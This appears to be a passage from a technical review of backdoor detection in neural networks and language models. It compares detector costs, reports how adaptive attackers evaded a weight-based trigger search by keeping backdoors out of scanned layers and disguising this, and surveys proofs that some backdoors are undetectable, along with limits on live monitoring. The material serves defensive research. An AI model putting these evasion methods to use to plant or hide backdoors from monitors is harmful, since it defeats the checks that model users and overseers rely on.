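| Adapter statistics | Once per upload | Training 500 labelled adapters per base model | 62 numbers for scaling, classifier and threshold | About a billion multiply-adds before release |
| Khilar's trigger search | Once per upload | Token vectors and clean fine-tunes for each base model | About 4 GB of token vectors, a clean model and clean scores | A search of the vocabulary before release |
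| HTell | Once per upload | Training 570 labelled classifiers | Settings for each architecture | About 13 ms before release on an RTX 3090 |
| MIST | At every model update | 15 rounds of training and fine-tuning | A clean test set, old histograms, and the mean and covariance of clean distances | One pass over the test set before release |
| Microsoft's scanner | Once per upload | Almost nothing | 27 test prompts for fixed replies | 510 outputs and the candidate tests before release |
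| WeightWatch | On every token | Decomposition and calibration for each model | About 10 MB of directions and 4,640 limits | Under 0.1% more arithmetic, plus any wait for the full answer |
| Mahalanobis monitor | On each token it scores | Mean and covariance of trusted activations | 67 MB per layer | 16.8 million multiply-adds per layer |
| BEAT | On every prompt | Answers to the probe alone | Those answers | Several short answers before the reply |

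## Attackers who know the detector, and proofs that some backdoors cannot be found

Most experiments so far tested detectors on backdoors that were not designed to evade them. But an attacker can read the published papers and run the detectors on a backdoored model before releasing it. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that such an attacker could evade WeightWatch. Khilar tried to evade the method that looks for a trigger token in the weight change.

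### Attacks on the trigger search

The search covers a fixed range of early layers. Most of Khilar's attackers tried to evade it only by restricting which weights they changed, to keep the backdoor out of those layers. The table shows how often the search still returned a token from the trigger.

| What the attacker did | Trigger token found |
|---|---|
| Made no attempt to evade the search | 14 of 14 |
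| Kept the backdoor out of some scanned layers | 12 of 14 |
| Kept it out of some scanned layers and disguised this | 10 of 12 |
| Kept it out of all scanned layers | 4 of 8 |
| Kept it out of all scanned layers and disguised this | 0 of 16 |
| Trained with knowledge of the score | 0 of 2 |

Attacks that avoided only some of the scanned layers usually left the backdoor working, but they did little to evade the search. All four misses came from one trigger, "Pelican dossier". Attacks that avoided all the scanned layers and also used a disguise defeated the search every time. One version destroyed the backdoor in four of eight models, but another left all eight backdoors working.

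The attacker who trained with knowledge of the score also sacrificed no performance. The search found both triggers without this training step and neither with it, although the backdoors still worked on every triggered prompt and clean accuracy stayed at 88%. Khilar considers this the most serious result in the paper. It rests on two triggers, with one training run at each of four settings.

The trigger remained in the weights. One of the two still ranked between second and eighth in the whole vocabulary. The other fell to between 161st and 863rd, but it came first in one part of layer 0. A defender could therefore report several candidates instead of one. Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms that would cause, and an attacker could train against the longer list too.

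Khilar settled on a fixed range of layers after trying three rules that chose layers by looking at the suspect's weights. It seems sensible to look where fine-tuning changed the model, but the attacker decides where that is:

- **Start at the earliest changed layers.** This rule found none of ten triggers once the attacker disguised the untouched layers.
- **Skip layers that changed much less than in clean fine-tunes.** Several cheap attacks defeated this rule. It also failed on backdoored models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, because it skipped every layer.
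- **Compare each layer with the suspect's other layers.** This rule survived the same disguise, but only by a margin of 4%, and Khilar expects a more patient attacker to break it.

Khilar concludes that an attacker can influence a detector if the suspect model's weights determine where it searches. WeightWatch has a similar weakness because it monitors the strongest directions in the suspect model's weight change. Searching a fixed range removes most of this influence, but an attacker who knows the range can put the backdoor outside it.

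### What "undetectable" means in a proof

An attack that defeats one detector may fail against another. Cryptographers have asked whether some backdoors defeat every possible detector. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first precise definitions and proofs.

The definition of an undetectable backdoor uses a game in which a referee flips a coin and hands an observer either a clean model or a backdoored one, and the observer has to say which it is. The observer's advantage is the absolute value of Youden's J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate), so guessing gives 0 and a perfect detector gives 1. If no observer can have an advantage above 0.01, a detector that catches 90% of the backdoored models must also flag at least 89% of the clean ones. A backdoor is undetectable if the advantage of every allowed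 observer shrinks towards zero as the network grows.

A black-box observer can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, while a white-box observer sees all the weights. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no observer using an efficient algorithm can detect it, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the network's size. It is statistically undetectable if even an observer with unlimited computing power cannot detect it.

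Later work extended the proofs to other networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) includes language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) covers modern image classifiers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa proved that backdoors can be statistically undetectable in one class of networks (*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, 2026).

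| Proof | Networks | Observer | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Any classifier | Efficient, can only query | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Two kinds of simple network with random features | Efficient, sees weights and training data | Certain lattice or graph problems are hard |
| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* | Networks that contain obfuscated circuits | Efficient, sees weights | A powerful form of program obfuscation exists |
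| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained convolutional networks and vision transformers | Efficient, sees weights | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Unlimited, sees weights | None |

### Computational undetectability

The computational proofs show that any efficient detector could also solve a problem that researchers believe has no efficient solution. One such problem is sparse PCA, the task of deciding whether a batch of random vectors varies slightly more along some unknown direction with few non-zero entries. With unlimited time, an observer could try every such direction, but no known efficient method succeeds when the extra variance is small enough. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that their white-box backdoors would therefore evade the spectral methods of Tran and Hayase, unless those methods also solved the underlying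 problem.

The black-box proof covers any classifier, but it protects the attacker only while the weights stay secret. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone who inspects the weights can easily find that backdoor. The 2024 extension to language models has a different limitation. Bogdanov and colleagues explain that even its clean models must contain obfuscated circuits, which ordinary language models don't have.

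The proof by Choudhary and colleagues comes closest to covering the models that people download. It shows that no efficient observer, even one with the original weights, can reliably distinguish their backdoored classifiers from clean reference models as the layers become very wide. The reference models are copies of the original with a little random noise added to the weights, and under the proof's conditions they almost always give the same answers as the original.

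Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training doesn't produce such reference models. Choudhary and colleagues reply that it doesn't have to, because a sound detector must pass any model that behaves like a clean one. Their reply holds for a detector that must classify every model correctly. But a hub could reject any copy with unexplained noise in its weights, even if it doesn't know whether the copy contains a backdoor.

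The experiments also show that the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to networks of practical size. On CIFAR-10, the original ResNet-18 and its reference models both averaged 86.8% accuracy, but the backdoored versions were only 78.3% accurate. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test that would often distinguish the backdoored models from the reference models. Vision transformers lost at most 1.4 points, so this test would be much weaker for them. Three existing detectors did poorly across all the networks, with an average advantage of 0.12. The attack success rate ranged from 61% to nearly 100%.

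Eggen and colleagues developed a backdoor for ResNet and vision transformers. It resisted the defences they tried, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.

### Statistical undetectability

The theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues applies to networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ input numbers to $m$, with $m$ much smaller than $n$. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, so that they never map very different vectors to nearby ones. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, as pixel values are.

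For such networks, even an observer with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about

$$\sqrt{m/n},$$

up to constant and logarithmic factors. With a million inputs compressed to 100, this is 0.01. The bound is nearly tight, because a simple test on the size of the first layer's weights achieves an advantage of the same order.

This backdoor lets its owner turn any input into a very different one that the network maps to almost the same output, rather than using a trigger to set off a payload. Clean networks of this kind contain such pairs too. An observer with unlimited computing power could find a pair by exhaustive search, but would learn almost nothing about whether someone had planted a backdoor. But the proof that only the owner can find such pairs efficiently relies on certain lattice problems being hard to solve.

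Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on small pictures of clothing, with a first layer that compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers. The square root of 256/784 is 0.57, so the theorem gives almost no protection at that size, though they did not calculate the exact figure. The network produces vectors for comparing pictures, because an output layer with only ten classes would compress too much to meet the second condition. The theorem therefore doesn't cover ordinary classifiers. It also doesn't cover language models.

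Where inspection can't work, a customer could instead demand proof that the provider ran the agreed training procedure, an option Goldwasser and colleagues discuss. This would take the provider considerably more work than ordinary training, and the customer would have to make sure the random numbers used in training were generated honestly. Such a proof also doesn't help a customer who relies on the provider to design the training.

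### Must a learned backdoor leave traces?

The white-box proofs assume an attacker who controls the weights or the random numbers used in training, but many attackers can only add examples to the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues expected this kind of poisoning to be detectable because spectral methods often find it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) makes a more general argument, which Khilar cites to explain why the trigger search can work despite the impossibility proofs.

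Let $S$ be the attacker's training examples, each labelled as triggered or not, and let $B(M,x)$ be 1 if the backdoor in model $M$ fires on input $x$. Then

$$h(x)=B(\text{Train}(S),x)$$

is a program that recognises triggers. If the backdoor fires on 97% of triggered inputs and 1% of others, $h$ has the same error rates. So anyone with as many labelled examples as the attacker can repeat the training and obtain an equally good trigger recogniser. It follows that an attacker can't use poisoning to install a trigger rule that no efficient algorithm can learn.

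Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two secret rules about lists of numbers. The attacker and defender each had 10,000 triggered examples. With the easy rule, the backdoor distinguished new triggered lists from others with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstruction reached 85% to 93%. With the hard rule, both were at about chance (50%). The attacker's models had partly memorised their training examples but hadn't learned the rule.

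The argument is sound, but it doesn't help a defender who has never seen the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a random 20-character password. A few labelled examples would reveal it immediately, but nobody could guess it. Kaneko says explicitly that the results concern reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting a backdoor.

The proof also does not show that training leaves readable traces in the weights, because it relies on repeating the training and never uses the suspect model's weights. For instance, Khilar's most successful attacker used two-word phrases as triggers, which are easy to learn from examples, but the search still failed to return them.

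Kaneko also tried to obtain labelled examples without knowing the trigger, by running an existing trigger-inversion method on the backdoored model. The backdoors fired only when several strings were all present. When the trigger required one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. When it required ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The inversion method was also given the payload as its target, and a real defender usually wouldn't know the payload.

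The argument is most relevant to a company that trains its own model on internet data. Someone who uploads a finished model may have used ordinary poisoning, but could also have set the weights directly, in which case the argument doesn't apply.

### What the theorems leave open for live monitoring

The proofs by Goldwasser, Choudhary and Bogdanov concern an observer who has not yet seen the trigger. They don't rule out that a live monitor could recognise the trigger when it arrives.

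Kaneko describes a 2025 study in which Christiano and colleagues analysed a game where the attacker chooses a function with a backdoor and the defender has to recognise the trigger when it arrives. The defender can win efficiently if the function belongs to an efficiently learnable class. Intuitively, the defender can train a replacement on the model's answers to ordinary inputs, then flag any input on which the two disagree. Activation-matched fine-tuning uses a similar idea. However, Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence always works for general circuits, assuming that strong program obfuscation exists.

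Even without a limit on computing power, the defender's best guaranteed confidence, as Khilar reports it, is about

$$\max\big(\tfrac12,\ 1-c\,V\varepsilon\big),$$

where $c$ is a constant, $\varepsilon$ is how often the backdoor changes the answer on ordinary inputs, and $V$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns the class of functions can fit. For large networks, $V$ can be in the billions. The guarantee is then no better than a coin flip unless the backdoor fires on fewer than about one ordinary input in a billion. This is a worst-case limit, so a monitor may do much better against the backdoors that attackers actually use.

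An operator can also try to disable a trigger without recognising it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that adds random noise to each input. To use this defence, the operator has to know roughly how much the trigger changes an input. An attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a trigger that still works despite the noise.

If a monitor catches triggered inputs, those inputs provide the labelled examples that Kaneko's argument requires. A trigger that is a fixed phrase might be obvious after one or two examples. For the easy number rule, however, the defender's accuracy was only 67% to 79% with 1,000 triggered examples, and an attacker may need to use the trigger only once.
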